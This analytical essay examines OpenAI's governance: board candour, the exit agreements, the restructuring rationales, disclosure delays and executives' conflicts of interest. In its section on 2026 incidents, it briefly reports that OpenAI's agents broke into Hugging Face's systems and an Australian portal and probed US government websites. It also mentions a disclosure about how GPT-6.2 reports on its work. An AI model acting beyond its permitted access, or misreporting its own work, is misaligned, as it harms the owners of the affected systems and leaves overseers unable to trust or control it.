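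Zilis, who was a director by then, testified that the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 without adequately informing it, according to Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the directors learned of the launch on Twitter. OpenAI has a partial excuse, because it regarded ChatGPT as a modest research preview built on a model that developers could already use, and almost nobody there expected its success.

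Altman denied the accusations. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley had all testified that he lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He blamed "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

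Some of these witnesses have reasons to be unfriendly. Murati now runs a rival AI company, and Zilis has children with Musk. But Sutskever had little to gain from damaging Altman. He holds a large stake in OpenAI, later regretted his part in the dismissal, and defended the company on the main question at the trial, saying its mission "is larger than the structure". Four people who worked closely with Altman gave broadly consistent accounts under oath, which is fairly strong evidence that he was not always candid with them.

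Misleading the board is more relevant to drift than secrecy towards the public. The nonprofit's control depended on directors who mostly did not work at OpenAI and relied on what its chief executive told them. Worries about competitors can't excuse misleading directors, since they have a duty to keep confidences.

After Altman returned, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his firing. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but not a full report. WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. It concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Altman rejoined the board the day the summary was published.

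The summary leaves open the directors' question of whether Altman had been candid with them. Conduct that doesn't require dismissal can still include misleading a board. The product safety finding also fits poorly with Murati's later account of a false statement about a safety review, although the firm may have known of that episode and judged it minor. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because OpenAI chose which conclusions to publish.

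Journalists have since obtained some of the underlying material. According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation in April 2026 drew on memos that Sutskever had compiled and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who once led safety work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. Amodei's notes deserve somewhat less weight because he is now a competitor, but he wrote them while he worked at OpenAI.

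### The exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Staff who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's net worth.

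Altman responded within a day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have been in its documents, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. Vox then published company papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to cancel such equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, as chief executives often do. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

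OpenAI fails nearly every part of the test in this case. Employees often learned of the condition only as they left, the public had no way to learn of it, and no rival could have gained from knowing. OpenAI did reverse the policy quickly once it became public, which counts somewhat in its favor.

The agreements also make other evidence less reliable. Former employees know better than almost anyone whether a laboratory has drifted, but for years OpenAI gave them a strong financial reason to keep quiet. The fact that so few of them criticised it before May 2024 is therefore very weak evidence of what they thought.

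### The word "safely"

OpenAI's tax form for 2024, released in November 2025, left the word "safely" out of its mission. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, was the first to notice, according to Gioino. He read the change as a sign that OpenAI was putting profit above the safety of its products, and warned that it would be hard to hold either board accountable for a goal that neither mission mentioned.

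OpenAI didn't announce the change, but it hid less than the headlines suggested. The new wording was nearly the same as the first line of its public 2018 Charter. In December 2024, eleven months before the form came out, OpenAI had also said publicly that it had rephrased its mission in those words. Gioino writes that "safely" was in every earlier filing, but in her own list the word appears only in the forms for 2022 and 2023. The earlier forms refer to "safe AI technology".

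For years, OpenAI described its mission in two ways. It used a short version in public and a stricter one on its tax forms, where it still promised to be free from the need for financial return. It dropped the stricter version in the first form it filed after completing a restructuring that made that promise untrue. It did not explain the change, though one sentence would have been enough.

### Three sets of reasons for one restructuring

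By May 2025, OpenAI had pursued its restructuring for more than a year, "first quietly, and then—as details leaked—in the ..." (Fortune, 2025). Reuters reported in September 2024 that OpenAI meant to end the nonprofit's control. In early October, investors agreed to put in $6.6 billion on condition that OpenAI restructured. OpenAI did not publish its own account until 27 December, so investors knew the terms and had committed money based on them before OpenAI explained anything to the public.

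In the December post, OpenAI was candid that it wanted the change because investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. But it never said outright that the nonprofit would lose control. Readers had to infer this from the statement that the new corporation would "run and control" the business while the nonprofit did charitable work.

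Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI after leading its policy work, saw "red flags" in the post because it left out how OpenAI would divide voting rights, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). His objection was a good one, since a company can issue conventional shares while a nonprofit keeps control. The main reason OpenAI gave in December therefore supported issuing those shares but not ending the nonprofit's control.

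Altman's May 2025 letter to staff and the public gave different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars to make its services "broadly available to all of humanity", and he attributed the end of the profit caps to competition. He did not mention investors' demands, which OpenAI's lawyers cited to California's attorney general that same month. Both accounts may be true.

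OpenAI's tone varied with its audience too. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* contrasts the lawyers' letter, which suggested that the petitioning nonprofits were acting in bad faith, with emails in which OpenAI offered some of them a partnership "built on trust, transparency, and shared goals". Lawyers often write more harshly than their clients, so the contrast alone proves little. But OpenAI later subpoenaed several groups that had opposed the restructuring, asking about their funding and possible ties to Musk, which could discourage legitimate objections.

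By October 2025 the emphasis had moved again, with Taylor stressing the money the Foundation would have before AGI arrives. He acknowledged that OpenAI had made "several changes" after talking to the attorneys general and said the company was better for them, but he did not list the changes or tell readers that the nonprofit's control had become narrower. "The nonprofit remains in control" was accurate about who appoints the directors, but a reader who remembered the old structure would have taken it to mean much more.

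A company can honestly change its reasons when circumstances change, and OpenAI's plan did change in May. But investors' demand for ordinary shares runs through all three versions. OpenAI stated that demand most plainly in December, when its plan was most aggressive, and relied on it less in public as criticism grew. If OpenAI believed its cross-subsidy argument, it had no need to do that, because an organisation that needs capital can say so without embarrassment.

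### Whether the May reversal was responsive

OpenAI's decision to keep the nonprofit in control can look like the test working as it should. The company announced a plan, people objected, and the company changed the plan before it took effect. It was also honest about why. Altman wrote that OpenAI had decided "after hearing from civic leaders" and after discussions with the two attorneys general, rather than presenting the change as the board's own idea.

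A responsive organisation listens to people who can't force it to act. The attorneys general could have gone to court, and the law gave them a strong case against the December plan. Ordinary critics had made similar arguments for months with no visible effect. OpenAI also gave up less than the announcement implied. It kept its plans to issue ordinary shares and end the profit caps, and the detailed safeguards came only as conditions that the attorneys general secured over the next five months.

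The reversal shows that OpenAI's investors could accept nonprofit control. According to ProMarket, Altman told journalists that SoftBank remained committed to its full investment under the revised plan. If so, OpenAI never needed to remove that control to get SoftBank's money, which makes the December plan look worse. OpenAI might reply that it learned this only by asking, but that would mean it proposed giving up a central safeguard before finding out whether it had to.

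The reversal is good evidence that outsiders with legal powers can still change OpenAI's course. It is only weak evidence that OpenAI would have changed course without them, because a company would probably have given in to two attorneys general whether it was adapting in good faith or drifting.

### Telling people about the incidents of 2026

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that its systems had been broken into, and four days later OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. OpenAI could not disclose its role before it knew of it, so the delay reflects poor monitoring more than concealment. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own accounts. The outside accounts make the disclosure more credible than OpenAI's report alone would, because the evaluators had the chance to contradict it.

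OpenAI learned in August of another breach, this one of an Australian portal, and reported it to the government in September. The owner of a breached system needs a private warning so that it can close the hole and check for damage, and it can act on an incomplete one. A company may reasonably spend days confirming what happened, and publishing details too early can help other attackers, but neither reason justifies a long delay in warning the owner. Even a couple of weeks would be hard to excuse at a company that was telling the public that month about its stricter controls.

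In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported. It disclosed the 20 September failure faster, within about five days. But it took 22 days to announce that it had ended the resulting pause, so for three weeks the public believed training was still on hold. OpenAI had said it would resume only when confident in its additional safeguards. Outsiders could have questioned that confidence if they had known training had resumed.

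By 2026, lawsuits, regulators and a planned share listing had made OpenAI more cautious about what it published. Its slowness to publish that year is therefore weaker evidence of drift than the exit agreements, which it wrote when few outsiders were paying attention.

### What OpenAI published without being asked

OpenAI has voluntarily disclosed a good deal, some of it unflattering. It gave notice in 2018 that it would publish less research, reported its forecasters' view that delaying GPT-4 would slow the race, and published its clause about careless rivals. Its disclosures also include its August 2026 warning about Astra and its November admission about how GPT-6.2 reports on its work.

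Most of these disclosures are about models, while the changes that outsiders had to find mostly concern how OpenAI governs itself, such as what it promises investors, what it demands of departing staff and which documents it will show. Drift in the organisation's constraints would explain this pattern better than a need to keep information from competitors, since a rival would learn more from a safety report on a model than from a conflict-of-interest policy. The table shows how people outside OpenAI first heard of each case.

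| Case | How outsiders heard | Marked as | Good reason for delay or silence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less publishing of research (2018) | Charter | Announced in advance | Not needed |
| For-profit talks (2017–18) | OpenAI's releases and court files, from 2024 | Announced afterwards, and partly found by others | Partly; negotiations were under way |
| Capped-profit company (2019) | OpenAI's post, days after the first funding round | Announced afterwards | Partly |
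| Withdrawal of governing documents (2022) | WIRED's request, December 2023 | Found by others | No |
| Rising profit caps | Press reports, 2023 | Found by others | Weak; the contracts were private |
| Altman's candour with the board (2023) | The directors' brief statement, then testimony in 2026 | Announced afterwards, without examples | Partly; it was a personnel matter |
| Exit agreements | Vox, May 2024 | Found by others | No |
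| Plan to end nonprofit control (2024) | Press in September, OpenAI in December | Found by others, though before it took effect | Partly |
| Revised restructuring (2025) | OpenAI's post in May, five months before closing | Announced in advance | Not needed |
| "Safely" dropped from the tax form | A scholar's reading of the form released in November 2025 | Found by others, though the new wording was already public | No |
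| Hugging Face breach (July 2026) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Found by others | Yes; OpenAI did not know |
| Australian portal breach (2026) | OpenAI's report to the government in September | Announced afterwards | Only for a short delay |
| Astra's possible Critical rating (August 2026) | OpenAI's post, weeks before release | Announced in advance | Not needed |
| End of the September pause (2026) | OpenAI's announcement, 22 days later | Announced afterwards | None that OpenAI has given |

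## Whether decision-makers gained personally

People sometimes keep an organisation's internal arrangements quiet because they profit from them, so the remaining test is whether decision-makers gained personally from a change. A change passes if nobody who approved it gained, or if those who stood to gain neither voted on it nor negotiated it.

### The rule against private inurement

US tax law has a similar test. It bans private inurement, which means passing a charity's assets or income to insiders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations*, none of a charity's net earnings may go "to the benefit of any private shareholder or individual". The US tax agency, the IRS, applies this to almost any use of a charity's assets by an insider, unless it is reasonable pay or a deal on terms that strangers would have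 agreed to. The ban is absolute, so even one small breach can endanger a charity's tax exemption, as the accounting firm EY (2026) points out.

An insider is someone with enough influence to steer the charity's money, whatever their title. Most employees aren't insiders, but a charity can also lose its exemption by mainly serving outsiders' private interests, according to another IRS guide.

Taking away a charity's exemption mostly hurts the charity, so since 1996 Congress has also taxed insiders who receive excess benefits. They owe 25% of the excess, and another 200% if they don't pay it back. Directors can largely protect a pay decision from challenge if board members without a conflict of interest compare it with pay at similar organisations, approve it and write down their reasons at the time.

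The rule doesn't stop a charity from owning a business whose staff hold shares. But the tax regulations treat a benefit from a company the charity controls as a benefit from the charity itself, so a founder's shares must amount to reasonable pay. Tax officials generally judge whether pay is reasonable by what the parties knew when they agreed to the deal, which protects people whose shares later rise sharply in value. Officials can compare the pay with pay at for-profit businesses, so OpenAI could point to what Google paid its researchers.

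Nonprofit Law Blog's *Private Benefit Rules* lists insider pay with no upper limit as a warning sign, citing a church that paid its ministers a percentage of its receipts. OpenAI's profit cap was a kind of upper limit for founders and staff, and it ended in October 2025. The IRS has not publicly accused OpenAI of breaking these rules.

OpenAI's own 2019 rule was stricter. It barred directors with a stake from votes where they had a conflict, and OpenAI applied it to decisions about paying out money to investors and employees. But the rule counted only stakes in the OpenAI partnership itself, so a director could own a third of a company that sold to OpenAI and still count as free of conflict.

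### Altman's missing shares

Altman told a Senate committee under oath in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. He held none directly, but The Nightly's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Elon Musk was not betrayed* reports that he has a stake in a fund that invested in the company. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) quotes him calling it a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. OpenAI's website disclosed this interest in 2023, so he wasn't hiding it, though he left it out of his answer to the senators.

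Altman's connection with the OpenAI Startup Fund was more awkward. The fund invests outside investors' money, about $175 million at first, in young AI companies. Axios reported in February 2024 that Altman legally owned it. OpenAI replied that this was a temporary arrangement to get the fund started quickly and that he had no financial interest in it. The next month, a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission showed that control had passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, later said that Altman had never told the board he owned it. If OpenAI's account is right, he made nothing from the fund, and the episode is mainly further evidence about his candour.

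In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was discussing a 7% stake for Altman as part of its restructuring. The stake would have been worth about $10.5 billion at the valuation of about $150 billion that OpenAI was then seeking, and about $60 billion at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, before dilution. Altman told staff there were no plans for a giant stake. Bret Taylor, the board chair, confirmed that directors had discussed giving Altman equity but said they had not considered specific figures. In October 2025 the company recapitalised without giving Altman any equity.

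Altman now thinks it was a mistake not to take equity in OpenAI. In a Vanity Fair interview published in October 2026, he said that having none had turned out to be a "big trust-destroying thing", because most people don't think about money that way. At the DealBook Summit later that year, Brockman said he had urged Altman to take shares when they set up the ownership structure, and Altman replied, "I should have listened to Greg." NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*, which reported the exchange, gives Altman's salary as about $76,000 a year.

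Altman declined a stake in OpenAI for seven years. That was a real sacrifice and is some evidence that money from the company did not drive his decisions, even though he regrets declining. The evidence would be weaker if the board gave him a large grant before the share listing, since he would then only have postponed the reward.

### Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI

Altman has much more money in OpenAI's business partners. At the Musk trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo produced a document listing Altman's interests in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, valued as of 31 December 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reported its contents. The table lists the five most relevant holdings, and the others were smaller stakes in software, AI hardware and drug development companies.

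| Company | Altman's stake | Business with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy (fusion power) | $1.7 billion | Agreement in 2024 to supply future electricity |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | Payment services |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | $258 million | Joint research |
| Cerebras (chips) | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal |
| Reddit (social media) | Sold by the end of 2025; worth over $600 million on the day it listed in 2024 | Content partnership in May 2024 |

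The first four stakes total about $2.6 billion, nearly two-thirds of Forbes's $4 billion estimate of Altman's net worth. Most of that value probably has little to do with OpenAI. Stripe, for instance, was a very large company long before ChatGPT.

Helion is the hardest case to defend. Altman first invested in 2015 and owns about a third of the company, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Helion has no revenue, and private investors value it at $5.4 billion, so a promise from a famous customer could easily affect its valuation. Each 10% rise would add about $170 million to Altman's stake. In a letter of 8 May 2026, the House Oversight Committee asked whether charitable funds were "artificially increasing the market value" of executives' other companies, GeekWire reported.

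Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion reached their 2024 agreement, and that he did not sign it. But in late 2022 he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. He stayed on Helion's board until March 2026, when the two companies were exploring a larger deal. He seems to have stayed out of the final decision but not the proposal. The board did at least know about his interest in Helion, and OpenAI does need a lot of electricity.

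Altman took part in negotiating the Reddit deal. He said that it grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to help because he knew the background best. Other people were in the room, and the board was to approve the final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal", which is generous, since a recused executive normally leaves the negotiating to others. Reddit's shares rose by about 10% after the announcement, which would have added some $60 million to a $600 million stake.

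A deal's size is a poor measure of the conflict of interest. Cerebras had by far the largest contract on the list, but Altman would have gained only $3.2 million even if the deal had doubled the company's value.

These holdings also matter to the argument that Altman would be more trustworthy if he owned shares in OpenAI. Shares would tie him to OpenAI's profits, while stakes in its suppliers reward him when OpenAI spends more, which could harm both the Foundation and the other shareholders. The 2019 voting rule did not address this conflict. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) lists Stripe, Cerebras and Helion among the dealings that Musk's lawyers raised. Ten Republican state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine the conflicts before OpenAI goes public.

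### Brockman's stake and his journal

Brockman disclosed in court on 4 May 2026 that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reports his answer as over $20 billion and perhaps up to $30 billion. At the March valuation, $30 billion is about 3.5% of the company. Ignoring any dilution since the testimony, the same share would be worth about $44 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*.

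If OpenAI was worth about $3 billion when it created the for-profit, 3.5% of it was worth around $105 million, and Brockman's original share was probably larger because later rounds diluted it. As pay, that would have been a lot for a charity to give an insider, but not outlandish for a co-founder of a leading AI company, especially since the shares might have ended up worthless. Legally, the value then would probably matter more than the $30 billion now.

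Musk's lawyer, Molo, questioned Brockman about a 2017 journal entry that read, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Drew, a reporter at The Information, wrote that in the same passage Brockman was considering different paths for OpenAI. Musk's side presented the entry as proof of greed. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that Molo asked why Brockman had not given most of his earnings to the Foundation. Brockman said he had earned the stake through "blood, sweat, and tears". The Slop News, a little-known site, reported that he objected to the "assumptions baked into the question".

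The entry deserves more weight than a public statement because Brockman wrote it for himself. It shows that he thought about getting rich while he and the other founders were deciding on a structure, but not that he would have chosen a different structure without that prospect. In private emails from the same period, Sutskever gave the cost of computing as the reason for raising money, and Brockman could have wanted $1 billion for himself while also believing that the project needed $10 billion.

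In another, more damaging entry from late 2017, which the judge quoted in a pretrial ruling, Brockman wrote that if the founders told Musk they were committed to the nonprofit and became a for-profit three months later, "it was a lie". He was at least aware of the problem, and OpenAI created the for-profit more than a year later. The entry is stronger evidence about honesty than about greed.

The Slop News also reports that part of Brockman's early compensation was a $10 million stake in Altman's family office, which manages Altman's wealth, and that Musk did not learn of this immediately. If this is true, Brockman had a financial reason to stay on good terms with Altman while both were directors. The source is weak, so the report shouldn't count for much without better confirmation.

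### Sutskever, the staff and the outside directors

Sutskever had more at stake than almost anybody when he voted to dismiss Altman. He confirmed under oath in a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. At the March 2026 valuation, each 1% of the company was worth $8.5 billion, so half a percent would be worth more than $4 billion.

Employees as a group have gained on a similar scale. In October 2025, according to press reports, current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation, a few weeks before the recapitalisation and long before any share listing. OpenAI's stock pay came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about a quarter of its revenue, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

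OpenAI's outside directors don't appear to have held shares in the company, which said on its website in 2023 that independent directors had none. But several had related business interests. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe app resells access to models from OpenAI and its rivals. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds customer-service agents with such models, and he has said he would step aside where the companies' interests overlapped. Adebayo Ogunlesi, a director since January 2025, heads an investment firm that owns data centres and power plants. Reid Hoffman, an early backer, left the board in 2023 because of his investments in other AI companies. Such interests aren't unusual on a technology board, but each of these directors could gain from OpenAI's growth in a way that the 2019 rule didn't cover.

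### What personal gain can and can't prove

A founder's large fortune barely helps distinguish drift from adaptation, because successful founders usually get rich either way. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of adapting companies worth hundreds of billions had made a founder a billionaire, and 95% of drifting ones. Learning of Brockman's stake would then raise the probability of drift from 50% to 51%. How a company handles conflicts of interest is better evidence. If 20% of adapting companies and 40% of drifting ones let executives negotiate deals with businesses they partly owned, finding such a deal would raise the probability from 50% to 67%.

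Equity also has a legitimate use in hiring and keeping AI researchers, who can earn fortunes elsewhere. OpenAI's 2016 tax form shows that it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million that year, while it was still purely a nonprofit. Donations could cover a few salaries like that, but not thousands. This argument is stronger for new recruits than for founders who had joined a nonprofit without expecting shares, though the founders could also have left for Google.

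A lack of equity doesn't settle whether a decision-maker gained personally either, as Altman's case shows. When Vanity Fair's editor asked whether he did the job for power, he said that this "would be closer to true" than money, then called it the most interesting and impactful job in the world. Many scientists and politicians would say something similar, and his answer isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but a board that checks only for shareholdings would miss this kind of motive.

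A leader's power is easier to observe than his motives, so one can count a change as a personal gain if it made him harder to dismiss or left fewer people able to overrule him. By this measure, Altman gained a great deal from the events of November 2023.

### Who gained in 2019, 2023 and 2025

| Change | Who gained money | Who gained power | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped-profit company (2019) | First investors and staff with stakes, including Brockman and Sutskever | Altman, as the new company's chief executive | A nonprofit board on which only a minority could hold stakes |
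| Altman's dismissal and return (2023) | Staff and investors, whose planned share sale survived | Altman, since three of the four directors who removed him left the board | First the board, then in effect staff and investors |
| Recapitalisation (2025) | Investors and staff, who got shares without caps; the Foundation, if OpenAI never grows enormous | Investors, whose interests directors must now weigh | Directors with no known direct shareholdings |

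OpenAI has not published how individual directors voted in 2019. Besides Brockman and Sutskever, a third director, Hoffman, had a financial connection to the company because his charitable foundation was among the first investors, though a charity's gain isn't a personal one. If OpenAI followed its own rule, a majority without stakes approved the company. But OpenAI announced the rule and the company at the same time, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule applied to the vote that created the company.

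Altman's removal in 2023 is the nearest thing to an experiment on whether personal stakes affected directors' decisions. *Non-profit motives* lists the six directors at the time: the co-founders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and three independents, D'Angelo, Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever and the independents voted to remove Altman, and Brockman took no part. Within three days Sutskever had changed sides. Both directors with large stakes, Brockman and Sutskever, then wanted Altman back, while the independents, who had no stakes, had voted to remove him. Investors had been about to buy staff shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman.

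We would expect that pattern if money decided the outcome. But Brockman, Sutskever and the staff also worked at OpenAI, unlike the independent directors, and people who had spent years building a company would want to save it even if they owned none of it. Fortune reported that Sutskever testified he signed the staff's letter to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. His first vote also went against his financial interest, which a director motivated only by money would not have risked.

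*Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review chapter, offers a better explanation of drift than individual greed. It argues that limiting shareholders' power cannot stop drift in companies such as OpenAI, because "superstakeholders" with large claims on future profits push for profit in shareholders' place. In 2023 OpenAI's employees had no right to appoint or remove a director, yet their threat to leave overturned the board's decision to fire Sam Altman. Fortune (2023) observed that a board answering to shareholders would not normally have risked such an exodus. Keeping people with financial stakes out of the vote therefore protected the nonprofit less than it seemed to.

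The 2025 recapitalisation looks better on paper, because Brockman had lost his board seat in 2023 and had no vote, and Altman received no shares. The charity also gained. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the charity's tax filing, which valued its shares at $140.2 billion and its rights to more at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. The charity had begun the year with about $14 million on hand, although that figure leaves out its claim to profits above the caps.

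But uncapping the shares could benefit the people who held them even if no director with a large personal stake voted for it. Brockman was president of the company that proposed the change, and investors had made their money conditional on it. As far as anyone can tell, the formal safeguard worked in 2025, but people who wanted the money still had many ways to press for the change.

### Musk's own interests

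Most of these figures became public because of Musk, who had an interest in hurting OpenAI because it competes with his AI company, xAI, now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* described the stakes of his lawsuit for OpenAI as perhaps existential. In February 2025 he also led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets, which the directors refused. Fortune (2025) explained that they were free to do so because they had a duty to the mission but none to accept the best price.

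Altman and Musk disagree about how large a stake Musk wanted in the 2017 talks. Altman testified that Musk at one point suggested taking 90% of a for-profit, according to California Insider, while Musk said he had proposed an initial majority that would shrink as others invested. Musk told Altman his control would be temporary, but Altman did not believe him, The Mendocino Voice reported. Musk had given about $38 million and thought his equity should reflect that he was the biggest donor, Bloomberg Government reported. He therefore can't consistently argue that personal shares in a for-profit OpenAI were a betrayal in themselves.

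Musk's interests are a good reason to discount his interpretation of Brockman's journals, but they don't change what the journals or the list of Altman's investments contain. OpenAI may be right that he sued to damage a competitor, but probably only a rival with expensive lawyers could have gotten these documents into open court. The jury's finding that he sued too late left the question of personal gain undecided.

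Listing its shares would require OpenAI to disclose some of this information regularly. US rules require a company to state in its prospectus how many shares its directors and top executives own, and to describe sizeable deals with businesses in which they have a material interest. OpenAI's filing of June 2026 is still confidential. When it becomes public, it should show whether Altman has received a grant and how OpenAI's directors handled the larger Helion deal. It probably won't show how the directors voted in 2019, or who first proposed removing the caps.
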